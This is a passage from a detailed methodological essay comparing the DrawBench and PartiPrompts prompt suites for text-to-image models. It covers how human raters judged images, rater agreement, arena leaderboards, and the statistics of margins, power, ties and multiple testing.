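PartiPrompts improves on DrawBench most clearly by recording a prompt's origin, such as Reddit, in a Note column instead of using it as a label. DrawBench's "Hovering cow abducting aliens" could be labeled either Reddit or Conflicting, but it would fit easily into PartiPrompts with the labels Animals and Imagination.

With two labels, an evaluator can also ask more specific questions, such as whether a model that does badly on Quantity miscounts everything or only animals. But the 12 categories and 11 challenges make 132 combinations, which average only about 12 prompts each, and the prompts are spread very unevenly among them. Comparing models on one label at a time is safer, since each challenge has about 148 prompts on average, against 18 per category in DrawBench.

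Even with a second label, prompts that test several skills remain a problem because each has only one challenge label. "Five green peppers to the right of two red onions" tests number, colour and position but counts only towards Quantity.

DrawBench's labels are more precise in some respects. It separates Colors from Positional, whereas PartiPrompts combines them in Properties & Positioning, even though Yu and colleagues treat colour bleeding and spatial errors as different failures. If reward fine-tuning made a model better at colours but worse at placing objects to the left or right, the combined score might not change. Unlike PartiPrompts, DrawBench also has a category for deliberate misspellings, and it swaps colours between objects more systematically.

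The two suites are only partly independent. Burcu Karagol Ayan co-wrote both papers, and Yu and colleagues thank the Imagen team for sharing nearly complete results before publication. Both suites include prompts for words on a storefront and for the donkey and the octopus. Winning on both is therefore weaker evidence for a model than winning on two lists written by people who had never been in contact.

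## How people rated the images, and what the first comparisons found

A prompt suite supplies only the text prompts, so the Imagen and Parti teams also had to decide how many images to show people, what to ask about them, and how to turn the answers into a result. The two teams made different choices at almost every step.

### Imagen: two sets of eight images

For each DrawBench prompt, Saharia and colleagues generated eight images with each of two models and showed both sets to a rater. They asked the rater "Which set of images is of higher quality?" and also asked which set better represented the caption. For each question, the rater could choose either set or answer "I am indifferent." The team ran a separate study for each of the 11 categories, with 25 raters in each, then pooled the answers to get overall percentages.

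Eight random images give raters some idea of how reliable a model is. If a model gets a prompt right one time in five, a rater who sees one image will probably see a failure, but a rater who sees eight has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success, usually among several failures. A set also shows how varied the images are, which matters because reward fine-tuning can make a model produce much the same picture every time. But neither question asked about variety, and raters had to decide for themselves whether one excellent image made up for seven poor ones.

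The "indifferent" option helps show how strong a preference is. Suppose 40% of raters prefer model A, 30% prefer model B and 30% have no preference. If the last group had to choose and split evenly, A would win 55% to 45%, and a reader couldn't tell that 30% of raters had no preference.

Saharia and colleagues did not screen out unreliable DrawBench raters, partly to save time and partly because they considered the task straightforward. In their COCO study, by contrast, they mixed control questions into batches of 50 images and discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right. That left 73 ratings per image for quality and 51 for alignment.

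Any raters who clicked at random on DrawBench would have pulled the result towards a tie, so they probably didn't create Imagen's lead, though they could have hidden smaller differences. Raters who always chose the first set would be a bigger problem if Imagen always came first. The paper's description of the procedure doesn't mention changing the order.

### Parti: the best image out of 16

Yu and colleagues showed annotators one image from each model. Each was the best of 16 according to CoCa, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Annotators chose which image had higher quality, mainly meaning realism, and which better matched the prompt. The team hid the models' names and randomised which image appeared on the left.

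Five people judged each pair, and a model won the prompt if it got at least three votes. The annotators were contractors paid by the hour, and the paper describes them as fluent non-native speakers of English.

This procedure measures what a model can produce when CoCa picks the best of 16 images. A model that gets a prompt right one time in five has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it would look nearly perfect if CoCa always ranked a correct image first. CoCa is less reliable than that, and it gave a low ranking to the images that correctly left out bananas. The comparison between the two Parti models was fair because CoCa picked the images for both, but the results don't describe what a user would get from a single attempt.

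Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images could also make the difference between a base model and its reward-tuned version harder to see, because it gives the base model some of the benefit of reward fine-tuning without any training.

Majority voting makes a lead look larger. If each of five annotators has a 60% chance of preferring model A on each prompt, A will win about 68% of the prompts. Yu and colleagues partly dealt with this by also charting how often each model received each number of votes, from zero to five, so readers can distinguish narrow wins from unanimous ones.

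The question about realism is a poor fit for a suite that includes paintings and diagrams, because a rater looking for realism could mark down the better image when the prompt asks for an oil painting. The Parti team noticed a related problem on COCO, where annotators who found XMC-GAN's image more realistic than Parti's mostly did so because Parti had produced a cartoon or illustration. That was a reasonable objection there, since COCO consists of photographs. Imagen's question about "higher quality" doesn't ask for realism, but it leaves raters to decide what quality means.

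### Imagen against its rivals

Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion (the method Stable Diffusion is based on) and VQGAN+CLIP, which uses CLIP to steer an image generator. Overall, raters preferred Imagen to each of the four on both fidelity and alignment.

Imagen's lead was less consistent on alignment than on fidelity, even though most DrawBench categories test alignment. Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on fidelity in all 11 categories, but clearly preferred it on alignment in only seven. Imagen beat GLIDE in ten categories on fidelity and eight on alignment. Both Imagen and DALL-E 2 did poorly on the Conflicting prompts, although Imagen often produced some good images, including of a panda making latte art. The team also found that GLIDE, the older of OpenAI's two models, was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at giving objects the right colours.

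The T5-XXL and CLIP text encoders tied on COCO but not on DrawBench. This comparison is closer to evaluating reward fine-tuning because it involved two versions of one model. It suggests that people using DrawBench can detect differences between closely related models, at least when one follows the prompts better. Reward fine-tuning, however, may mainly change how the images look.

### Parti against a smaller version and an image search

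Yu and colleagues used PartiPrompts to compare the largest Parti model, which has 20 billion parameters, with a 3-billion-parameter version and with the retrieval baseline, which returns an existing image. The percentages below are the share of prompts on which the largest model won the majority vote.

| Opponent and prompts | Realism | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Parti 3B, PartiPrompts | 56.8% | 62.7% |
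| Retrieved images, PartiPrompts | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Retrieved images, COCO | 45.2% | 55.2% |

The extra parameters helped more with following the prompt than with realism. Yu and colleagues think this is because realism depends largely on the component that converts Parti's codes into pixels, and both versions used the same one.

The larger model's clearest gains were in the Abstract, World Knowledge, Vehicles and Arts categories. The two versions matched the prompt equally well on Produce & Plants, and annotators slightly preferred the smaller model's realism on Outdoor Scenes.

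The larger model won on matching the prompt for all 11 challenges. It also won on realism overall, but sorting the prompts by challenge showed that it did not win on realism for Basic prompts, such as "a snail". The team suggests that 3 billion parameters are already enough for these prompts, and that the larger model may even do slightly worse. A reward-tuned model could likewise improve on elaborate scenes while getting worse at simple requests.

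The results against retrieved images are harder to explain. On COCO, annotators more often judged the retrieved images more realistic than Parti's, as expected of real images. On PartiPrompts, they more often chose Parti's as more realistic, although the retrieved images were also real. Yu and colleagues present the PartiPrompts result as evidence that Parti's images are realistic.

But annotators may also have had trouble judging realism separately from the match to the prompt. If the prompt asks for a toaster shaking hands with a microwave, a rater may mark down a photograph of an ordinary toaster for realism as well as for not matching the prompt. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. If raters do mix the two judgments, a reward-tuned model that makes prettier images could also gain votes on alignment without following prompts any better.

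Neither team asked people to compare Imagen with Parti, so these results don't show which of Google's two models was better.

### How much raters agree

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image models, including those that introduced Imagen and Parti. Only 20 used human ratings. Of those 20, four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported a standard measure of agreement between raters.

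The team then measured agreement on both suites. They generated images with four public models (LAFITE, a small version of GLIDE, CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4) and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three people rated each image, seeing one image at a time and scoring its fidelity and alignment from 1 to 5. The researchers chose single-image ratings because a side-by-side win may only mean that the other model is weak, and the result becomes hard to use once that model is out of date.

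The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance.

| Prompts | Number used | α for fidelity | α for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PartiPrompts | 1,337 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| DrawBench | 200 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

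Agreement among raters on DrawBench was poor. Otani and colleagues suggest that its long, obscure and misspelled prompts are hard to judge, particularly when a model fails badly. Raters spent a median of 14 seconds on each DrawBench task, compared with 18 on the other two sets, so they do not seem to have given the harder prompts extra thought. Comparing agreement on DrawBench with agreement on COCO is not quite fair, because only the COCO study included real photographs, which raters could easily agree deserved high scores.

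The averages can still be useful despite low agreement, since raters' individual quirks can cancel out over many ratings. Stable Diffusion was clearly best for alignment on both suites, averaging 3.99 on DrawBench and 4.07 on PartiPrompts. The other three models scored between 3.29 and 3.49, and the team found no significant differences among them.

On COCO, the same three models had ranged from 2.96 to 3.73, so the easier captions separated them better. The Imagen team had complained of the opposite problem, that COCO captions were too easy to distinguish strong models. Prompts don't help distinguish models when all of them fail or all of them succeed, so a suite's usefulness depends partly on which models are being compared.

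### Who the raters are and what they have to answer

Otani and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters, using 200 COCO captions, half with real photographs and half with images from Stable Diffusion. Workers who only had to be adults with a good record on the website took a median of 12 seconds per task. Their ratings of alignment had an agreement of 0.10, and they gave the Stable Diffusion images an average fidelity score of 3.81. Workers with the website's "Masters" qualification for good performance took a median of 25 seconds, had an alignment agreement of 0.44 and gave the same images an average fidelity score of 2.65.

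This makes Saharia and colleagues' decision not to filter DrawBench raters look riskier than they suggested. But someone who scores every image too generously may still be able to pick the better of two sets, so the finding doesn't apply directly to Imagen's results.

Agreement also rose when the researchers replaced general labels with specific ones, from 0.18 to 0.39 on fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 on alignment. The specific fidelity question asked whether an image looked AI-generated or real. DrawBench originally asked which set was "of higher quality", which is closer to the general version.

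Careful human ratings are worth the effort because automatic scores can be misleading. LAFITE, which its developers had trained partly to raise its CLIP scores, averaged 0.82 on COCO captions, above the real photographs' 0.76. But when people rated how well the images matched their captions, they gave LAFITE 3.73 out of 5 and the photographs 4.78. LAFITE is not reward-tuned in the modern sense, but training it towards an automatic score had a result similar to reward overoptimisation.

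### When a different rating task changes the winner

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested whether the way people rate images affects which model ranks highest. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and a later version of Imagen on their own set of about 2,000 prompts. They resampled half from existing collections to cover more skills, and wrote the other half, mostly with a language model, to test particular skills at different levels of difficulty.

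Forty people did the rating, which took 2,675 hours and produced about 108,000 answers. They used four methods, which Wiles and colleagues call templates:

- In the Likert template, a rater scores how consistent an image is with its prompt, from 1 to 5.
- In the word-level template, a rater marks each word of the prompt as aligned with the image or not.
- In the question template, a rater answers a list of questions that a program has derived from the prompt.
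- In the side-by-side template, a rater picks which of two images better matches the prompt, or answers "Unsure".

All four concern alignment, so the study does not test how people judge image quality.

Both the prompts and the template affected how the models ranked. SDXL had the highest average on the resampled prompts, and Muse had the highest on the skill-based ones. On the resampled prompts, Imagen came last under the Likert template, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last under the question template. When Wiles and colleagues counted only statistically significant differences, Muse and SDXL were about level on the resampled prompts, so some of the changes in rank were probably noise. They argue that researchers should establish which differences are significant before ranking models.

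Raters agreed with each other less when rating images side by side, the method both Google teams used, than when using the word-level and question templates. Alpha was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons. Otani and colleagues had expected people to find comparisons easier and answer them more consistently.

One possible reason for the difference is that the word-level and question templates combine several small answers into each score, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Raters may also disagree about a pair because the two images are equally good. This probably happens often when a study compares a base model with its tuned version, so low agreement there doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

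The templates also gave conflicting results for individual images. On the prompts with the most consistent ratings, scores from the other three templates predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. Two templates can therefore favor the same model overall but often give different results for a particular pair of images.

Raters disagreed about some prompts under any template. "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" requires a rater to know the Scottish soft drink, and people can reasonably differ about what counts as "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts with consistent ratings, which left 531 of the resampled thousand and 725 of the skill-based thousand. On the remaining skill-based prompts, all four templates produced the same ranking of the models.

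DrawBench's "Jentacular" and PartiPrompts' "meaning of life" would probably fail this kind of filter. But the researchers acknowledge that filtering can remove meaningful prompts and leave easier ones. People do ask image generators for futuristic sculptures, and a developer would want to know if reward fine-tuning made those images worse.

### PartiPrompts in developers' reports

Developers soon began to use PartiPrompts to compare released models, often with only part of the list. *SDXL* (2023) compares Stability AI's SDXL with Midjourney v5.1, a commercial rival. The SDXL team took five random prompts from each category and generated four images per prompt with each model. People preferred SDXL in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons. Five prompts from each of 12 categories would make 60 prompts, with an average of about 286 comparisons each. The result is therefore precise for those 60 prompts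 but gives much less information about the other 1,500 or so.

*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes a different selection. The researchers dropped the Basic prompts, most of which they said were single words, and took every fourth remaining prompt, for a total of 128. That total is puzzling, because more than 1,000 PartiPrompts have other challenge labels, and a quarter of those would be over 250. Leaving out Basic prompts also removes the one challenge on which Parti's larger model had not won on realism, and means a team can't find out whether its model has got worse at simple prompts.

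*Infinity* (2024), a paper on the image generator of the same name, combined a random sample of PartiPrompts with prompts from other human writers to make a list of 360, with more prompts about faces, bodies and movement. People were the subject of 28% of the list.

In Saharia and colleagues' COCO study, raters found Imagen's picture more photorealistic than the real photograph in about 39% of comparisons, and in about 44% once the team removed captions that mentioned people. Imagen was evidently worse at drawing people than at drawing other things, which was a good reason to test its images of people more thoroughly.

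Later studies asked raters different questions. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, raters compared models on PartiPrompts for visual aesthetics, prompt following and typography. The team reports that its largest model beat the leading open and proprietary models of the time. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) describes a study that used 200 of the PartiPrompts prompts and asked unpaid volunteers a single question about both alignment and quality.

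| Study | How the images look | How well they fit the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Saharia and colleagues | Which set is "of higher quality" | Which set better represents the caption |
| Yu and colleagues | Which image is of higher quality, mainly in realism | Which image is the better match |
| *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* | Visual aesthetics | Prompt following, with typography as a separate question |
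| *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* | Which image is of higher quality and "aesthetically more pleasing" | Which image follows the text more faithfully |
| *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* | Combined with the question about the prompt | Which image better satisfies the prompt "while preserving overall visual quality" |

Asking raters about aesthetics instead of realism could change the outcome for a reward-tuned model. Reward models tend to favour bright, sharply detailed images, according to Kao and colleagues. Raters might find these images more pleasing but less realistic than the alternatives. The single combined question could also hide a trade-off between beauty and accuracy.

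The studies also counted votes differently. Yu and colleagues reported majority decisions, while the 2026 study counted each person's vote separately, so the same votes would produce different percentages. A claim that a model "won 60% on PartiPrompts" therefore means little without knowing which prompts the team used, what it asked raters and how it counted their answers.

OpenGenAI, a group on Hugging Face, turned PartiPrompts into a public game. Visitors saw images that Kandinsky 2.2, SDXL, Würstchen and Karlo had already generated for a prompt, and chose the one that fitted it best. Each round had ten prompts, and the leaderboard showed results overall, by category and by challenge. The game also recorded cases in which no model had solved the prompt. The original Parti comparison did not have this option, so raters had to choose one of two images even when both were bad.

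### Voting arenas

By 2026, the most prominent rankings of image models came from public voting sites that did not rely on either suite. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks visitors to choose the image that best represents a prompt. After 30 images, it shows them a ranking based on their choices. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that Midjourney v6 was ahead of more than a dozen other models when the site launched.

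Arena, the platform whose votes Ban and colleagues used, is much larger than any study with the 2022 suites. On 16 December 2025, when the site was called LMArena, its *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had about 3.8 million votes on 37 models. By 3 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed about 5.4 million votes on 66 models, so the count had grown by an average of about 9,000 votes a day. By comparison, having five people answer one question about every prompt in PartiPrompts takes about 8,200 votes.

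In June, a model from OpenAI was first with a score of 1384, and one from Reve was second with 1280. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the leader would win about 65% of direct comparisons between the two. A Google model was third with 1269, too close to Reve's score for Arena to separate them with confidence.

Arena has several advantages over a fixed list of prompts. Visitors type their own, so the results reflect what at least some people want from an image generator, and developers can't prepare for a known set of prompts. Arena also compares new models with current ones, which avoids Otani and colleagues' objection that the models in a side-by-side study soon go out of date.

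A researcher can't repeat an Arena result exactly, because the prompts and voters keep changing. A single vote for the better image also doesn't show whether the voter preferred its looks or its match to the prompt.

Arena is also a less independent test when a developer has used its votes to train a reward model, as Ban and colleagues did. The people who then voted on their tuned model were largely the same people whose preferences had shaped it. That is a fair test if those voters resemble the model's future users, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else. With a fixed suite, a developer can recruit different raters, show them the base and tuned models' images for the same prompts, and ask about fidelity and alignment separately.

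## What 200 or 1,600 prompts can and cannot detect

If the Imagen team had written a different 200 prompts of the same kind, its raters would have produced somewhat different percentages. This uncertainty depends mostly on how many prompts a study uses.

### The margin of error

Suppose raters compare a base model with its tuned version and give one verdict per prompt, with no ties. If the tuned model wins a share p of n prompts, the 95% margin of error is

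margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share a study measures and the true share it would measure with unlimited similar prompts. In about 95% of studies, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The table gives this margin for nearly even models, along with the smallest true advantage that a study of each size would detect at least 80% of the time.

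| Prompts | Example | Margin | True split found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | All of PartiPrompts | ±2.5 points | 53.5 to 46.5 |
| 200 | All of DrawBench | ±7 points | 60 to 40 |
| 148 | An average PartiPrompts challenge | ±8 points | 61 to 39 |
| 46 | The Abstract category | ±14 points | 70 to 30 |
| 38 | The Reddit category | ±16 points | 72 to 28 |
| 10 | The Conflicting category | ±31 points | 92 to 8 |

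A tuned model that wins 110 of DrawBench's 200 prompts scores 55%, but its true share could plausibly be between 48% and 62%. The same score on PartiPrompts' 1,600 prompts would be clear evidence of an improvement.

The formula is only a rough approximation for the smallest categories, so it is better to count the possible outcomes directly. With ten prompts, two equally good models will split the wins 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so a model has to win at least nine to reach the usual 5% significance level. In Rare Words, which has seven prompts, it has to win all seven.

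These margins are also too narrow when prompts resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for this in tests of language models. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. The 21 prompts in DrawBench's Text category would give a margin of ±21 points if they were independent, but if a model's result depended only on which of the seven phrases it had to write, the margin would be ±37 points.

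### How large an advantage a study is likely to find

The last column of the table comes from a power calculation. Power is the chance that a study gives a significant result when a real difference exists. For a result to be significant, the measured share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. One standard error near an even split is 0.5/√n, so the number of prompts needed is roughly

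n = (1.4/d)²

where d is the true advantage over 50%, written as a fraction. A true 55:45 split has d = 0.05 and needs about 780 prompts, almost four times as many as DrawBench has.

A study using DrawBench's 200 prompts would detect a true 55:45 advantage little more than a quarter of the time. When it did, it would overstate the advantage, because a model has to win at least 115 prompts, or 57.5%, to reach significance. Published winning margins on short prompt lists are therefore likely to be too large, particularly if researchers don't publish studies that find nothing.

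Ban and colleagues' best tuned model achieved a win rate of about 60% over the base model, which is about the smallest gain that DrawBench can reliably detect. If tuning made a model better or worse by half that much, the result would probably not be significant.

*EPIC* (2026) describes a system that checks each generated image against its prompt, then edits the image or generates a new one if something is wrong. The researchers compared it with ordinary generation from the same model, and with three other methods, on all 200 DrawBench prompts. Three volunteers judged each pair of images, and ties counted as half a win. Against ordinary generation, EPIC's win rate was 54.1% on alignment (95% interval 50.1% to 58.0%) and 51.3% on quality. After the researchers corrected for making four comparisons on each question, none of the differences was significant.

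An automatic test on 199 of the same prompts did find a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, broke the prompts into 703 requirements, and a second model, Qwen3-VL, checked the images for each one. EPIC scored 77.6 out of 100 and ordinary generation scored 65.3, a significant difference. EPIC may have followed the prompts better, and the human study may have been too small to confirm it. But EPIC also uses Qwen3-VL while improving its images, so the test may miss some of the same errors that EPIC does, and people may not care about every requirement.

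The EPIC paper rightly warns that its human results "do not establish equivalence between methods." This matters even more for reward fine-tuning, because a developer may want to show that tuning did no harm. If the two models are in fact equal, ruling out a loss of more than 3 points requires a margin of error of at most 3 points, which takes about 1,070 prompts. PartiPrompts has enough, with about 1,600, but DrawBench has only 200.

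### Why more raters cannot replace more prompts

A team that has only 200 prompts might hope to make up for it by hiring more raters. This helps at first, but not for long. If each of P prompts gets R votes, the variance of the overall result, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(vote)/(P·R)

The term σ²(prompt) measures how much a model's true share of the vote varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a tuned model might be much better at portraits and worse at counting. The term σ²(vote) measures how much people disagree about the same prompt. Adding raters reduces only the variance that comes from this disagreement.

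Suppose two models each win half the votes overall, but the tuned model's share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then σ²(prompt) is 0.2², or 0.04. A single yes-or-no vote has a total variance of 0.25, so σ²(vote) is the remaining 0.21.

| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Total votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±4.0 points |
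| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | ±2.5 points |

In this example, 1,000 votes on 1,000 prompts are about as informative as 5,000 votes on 200 prompts, and one vote on each of 1,600 prompts is more informative than any number of votes on DrawBench's 200.

The 20-point figure is an assumption, but the result is realistic. The EPIC study collected three votes on each of 200 prompts, and its margins were between 3 and 4 points.

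SDXL won 54.9% of votes against Midjourney v5.1, but the votes appear to concern only 60 prompts. If SDXL's share varied between prompts as much as in the example, the formula gives a margin of about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point if every vote were independent. With the wider margin, an even split over the whole of PartiPrompts would be just about plausible.

Resampling whole prompts is a simple way to avoid this mistake. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* drew 200 prompts at random from its 200, allowing repeats, kept all the votes on each prompt together, and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times and took the range that contained 95% of the results. The EPIC team used the same method.

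Researchers who study human ratings disagree about how to divide a fixed budget. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies from almost 140,000 professional ratings of machine translations. Rating each document once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also recommends against collecting several judgments per summary.

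*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), by contrast, advises using more workers per item, because in its simulations 100 items needed at least ten ratings each to reveal small effects. That advice is compatible with Riley and colleagues' finding, since going from three ratings per item to ten also increases the total number of ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) challenges the finding more directly. It reports that using fewer items with more responses each can make results more reproducible with fewer responses overall. Some of the study's several ways of scoring models probably depend on getting the verdict on each item right. For a simple average share of votes, the formula favours more prompts.

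Relying on a handful of raters is still a problem. The formula assumes each vote comes from a different person, but someone who loves bright colours will favour bright images on every prompt. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that results look less significant, and studies need more raters, when the analysis accounts for each person's habits across items. Ten people who each rate 20 prompts are better than one person who rates all 200, though both give 200 votes.

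Generating more images per prompt helps in a similar way to adding votes. Miller considers a hypothetical test of 198 questions, nearly as many as DrawBench's 200 prompts. Taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models' scores from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller's assumptions imply a slightly smaller variance, which would make these figures about 12.9 and 6.8.) Taking more than ten answers would reduce the detectable difference little further, because the questions themselves still differ.

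The random seeds used to generate the images can still shift scores noticeably, though. The EPIC team ran each method with five seeds on a fixed set of 240 prompts, and the score for ordinary generation had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across seeds. With one image per prompt, a 2-point difference between two models could easily come from the seeds alone.

### Testing every label

Researchers who find no overall difference between two models may look for one in the separate categories. If the models are equally good, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 11 independent tests, one for each DrawBench category, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. With 23 tests, for the 12 categories and 11 challenges of PartiPrompts, it would be 69%. This second figure is approximate because each PartiPrompts prompt counts towards both a category and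 a challenge, so the tests aren't independent. Even so, a team that runs all 23 on two equally good models will get about one false alarm on average. Asking about both fidelity and alignment doubles the number of tests.

The Holm correction is a common remedy. It orders the tests by p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this uneven if the models are equally good. With 11 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This makes the small categories almost useless on their own. A model has to win all ten prompts in Conflicting for that category to pass at 0.05/11, and winning all seven in Rare Words isn't enough unless most of the other categories have already passed.

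The EPIC paper compared five methods in pairs on ten skills, which made 100 tests, using a separate list of 600 prompts. EPIC passed 60.9% of the 87 checks on writing text, and ordinary generation passed 41.4%. Even this lead of almost 20 points was not significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests.

A developer can avoid most of this loss of statistical power by choosing which labels to test before anyone sees the images. Someone who suspects that tuning has made a model worse at counting can test Quantity alone at the full 5% level. Results for the other labels can still suggest what to test next.

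### Ties, and the case of 50 wins to 38

So far every prompt has had a winner, but in practice two closely related models often tie.

Krojer and colleagues encountered this when they tested versions of Stable Diffusion on the 104 prompts in the six DrawBench categories they used. They trained one version further on COCO images and captions. Another version, HardNeg, also learned from deliberate mismatches, such as a caption about goats keeping watch on a herd of men. Using two seeds per prompt, they generated 208 pairs of images. One of the researchers judged which image in each pair fitted the prompt better, without knowing which model had made it.

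Against the original Stable Diffusion, HardNeg won 60 comparisons, lost 33, and tied 115. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 93 decided comparisons would happen less than 1% of the time. Against the version trained without mismatches, HardNeg won 50 and lost 38. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that HardNeg's 50 to 38 lead is not significant, but they say it indicates that training on mismatches is useful. That interpretation is too generous, because the result is also compatible with a small disadvantage. HardNeg won 57% of the decided comparisons, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If 57% were the true share, the researchers would have needed about 420 decided comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result, and they had 88. At the same rate of ties, getting 420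 would take about 1,000 pairs of images.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks because the two seeds' images for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, if both images always received the same verdict, even the 60 to 33 result would be only borderline significant. One person did all the judging, so neither result shows whether other people would agree.

How researchers count ties can change the headline figure a great deal. HardNeg beat the original model 65% to 35% when ties were left out, but 56% to 44% when each tie counted as half a win, the method the EPIC team used. Both are legitimate summaries of the same judgments, so a study should report the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

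Forcing raters to choose a winner can increase the number of prompts a study needs. Suppose two models tie on 60% of prompts, and one of them wins 60:40 on the rest. If raters can answer "tie", a study needs about 490 prompts to detect the difference. If they have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the overall split shrinks to 54:46, and the study needs about 1,220. Real raters may not pick at random, since some may choose the prettier image.

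*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) used both approaches to test a method of rewriting prompts. The study used 2,000 prompts from each of three sources, allowed ties, and tested significance only on the prompts with a winner. People then judged the image pairs from one source again without the option of a tie, and the rewriting method was still ahead. That supports the direction of the result, though the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

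### Prompts that models have outgrown

Ties become more common as models improve. Once both models can draw "A blue colored dog" every time, that prompt no longer helps compare their alignment, and DrawBench effectively has fewer than 200 prompts.

The clearest evidence of this comes from GenEval, a newer list of 553 simple prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments of images that eight models generated from these prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% of the prompts right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% right using prompts rewritten to add detail, and three other recent models scored at least 94.8%. If one model fails on 3.3% of prompts and another on 5.2%, their results can differ on at most 8.5% of the prompts, or 47 of the 553.

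GenEval's automatic scorer had hidden this. It uses an object detector trained on COCO photographs, and its scores had closely matched people's judgments of images from earlier models. But it scored Gemini's images from the original prompts at 75.4%, while people scored them at 93.1%. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. Dining tables in COCO, for example, are usually seen from above and surrounded by chairs or people, so the detector could miss a table that looked different.

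GenEval 2, which replaces GenEval, has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The best model got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, so later models have plenty of room to improve.

DrawBench and PartiPrompts use human judges, so a detector's mistakes don't affect their results, but their prompts can still become too easy. Many of DrawBench's templated prompts are similar to GenEval's, so they were probably the first to become too easy for current models. The same is likely true of Basic prompts in PartiPrompts, such as "a snail".

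DrawBench as a whole does not seem as close to its ceiling as GenEval. FLUX.2-Klein-9B, the model behind EPIC, scored 65.3 out of 100 on DrawBench in the automatic check of its prompts' requirements, and 34.2 on GenEval 2 with a similar scoring method. DrawBench is much easier than GenEval 2, but the model still appears to miss many of DrawBench's requirements.

Automatic alignment scores on DrawBench are also rising. One such score, VQAScore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked if an image shows what the prompt describes. *RAISE* (2026) reports a VQAScore of 0.778 for FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model, and the EPIC team reports 0.856 for FLUX.2-Klein-9B. The two teams may have set up the scorer differently, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less with human judgments of image generators released after the vision-language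 model it used.

Some DrawBench prompts may also be easier than they look. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports experiments in which image generators received a representation of each prompt that left out the context around its words. The generators often produced faithful images anyway, although they failed on some prompts. A prompt that a model can satisfy without that context does little to test whether the model understands the sentence as a whole.

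Researchers can keep the old lists and add harder ones. In *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested their models on DrawBench, PartiPrompts, GenEval 2 and another newer list. This allows comparison with earlier work without relying only on prompts that most models now get right.

### Rare failures

An average preference can also hide a serious but rare fault. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests, the chance that it never appears in n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of requests, that chance is about 13% with 200 prompts and practically zero with 1,600. For a fault that affects one request in 1,000, it is 82% with 200 prompts and 20% with 1,600.

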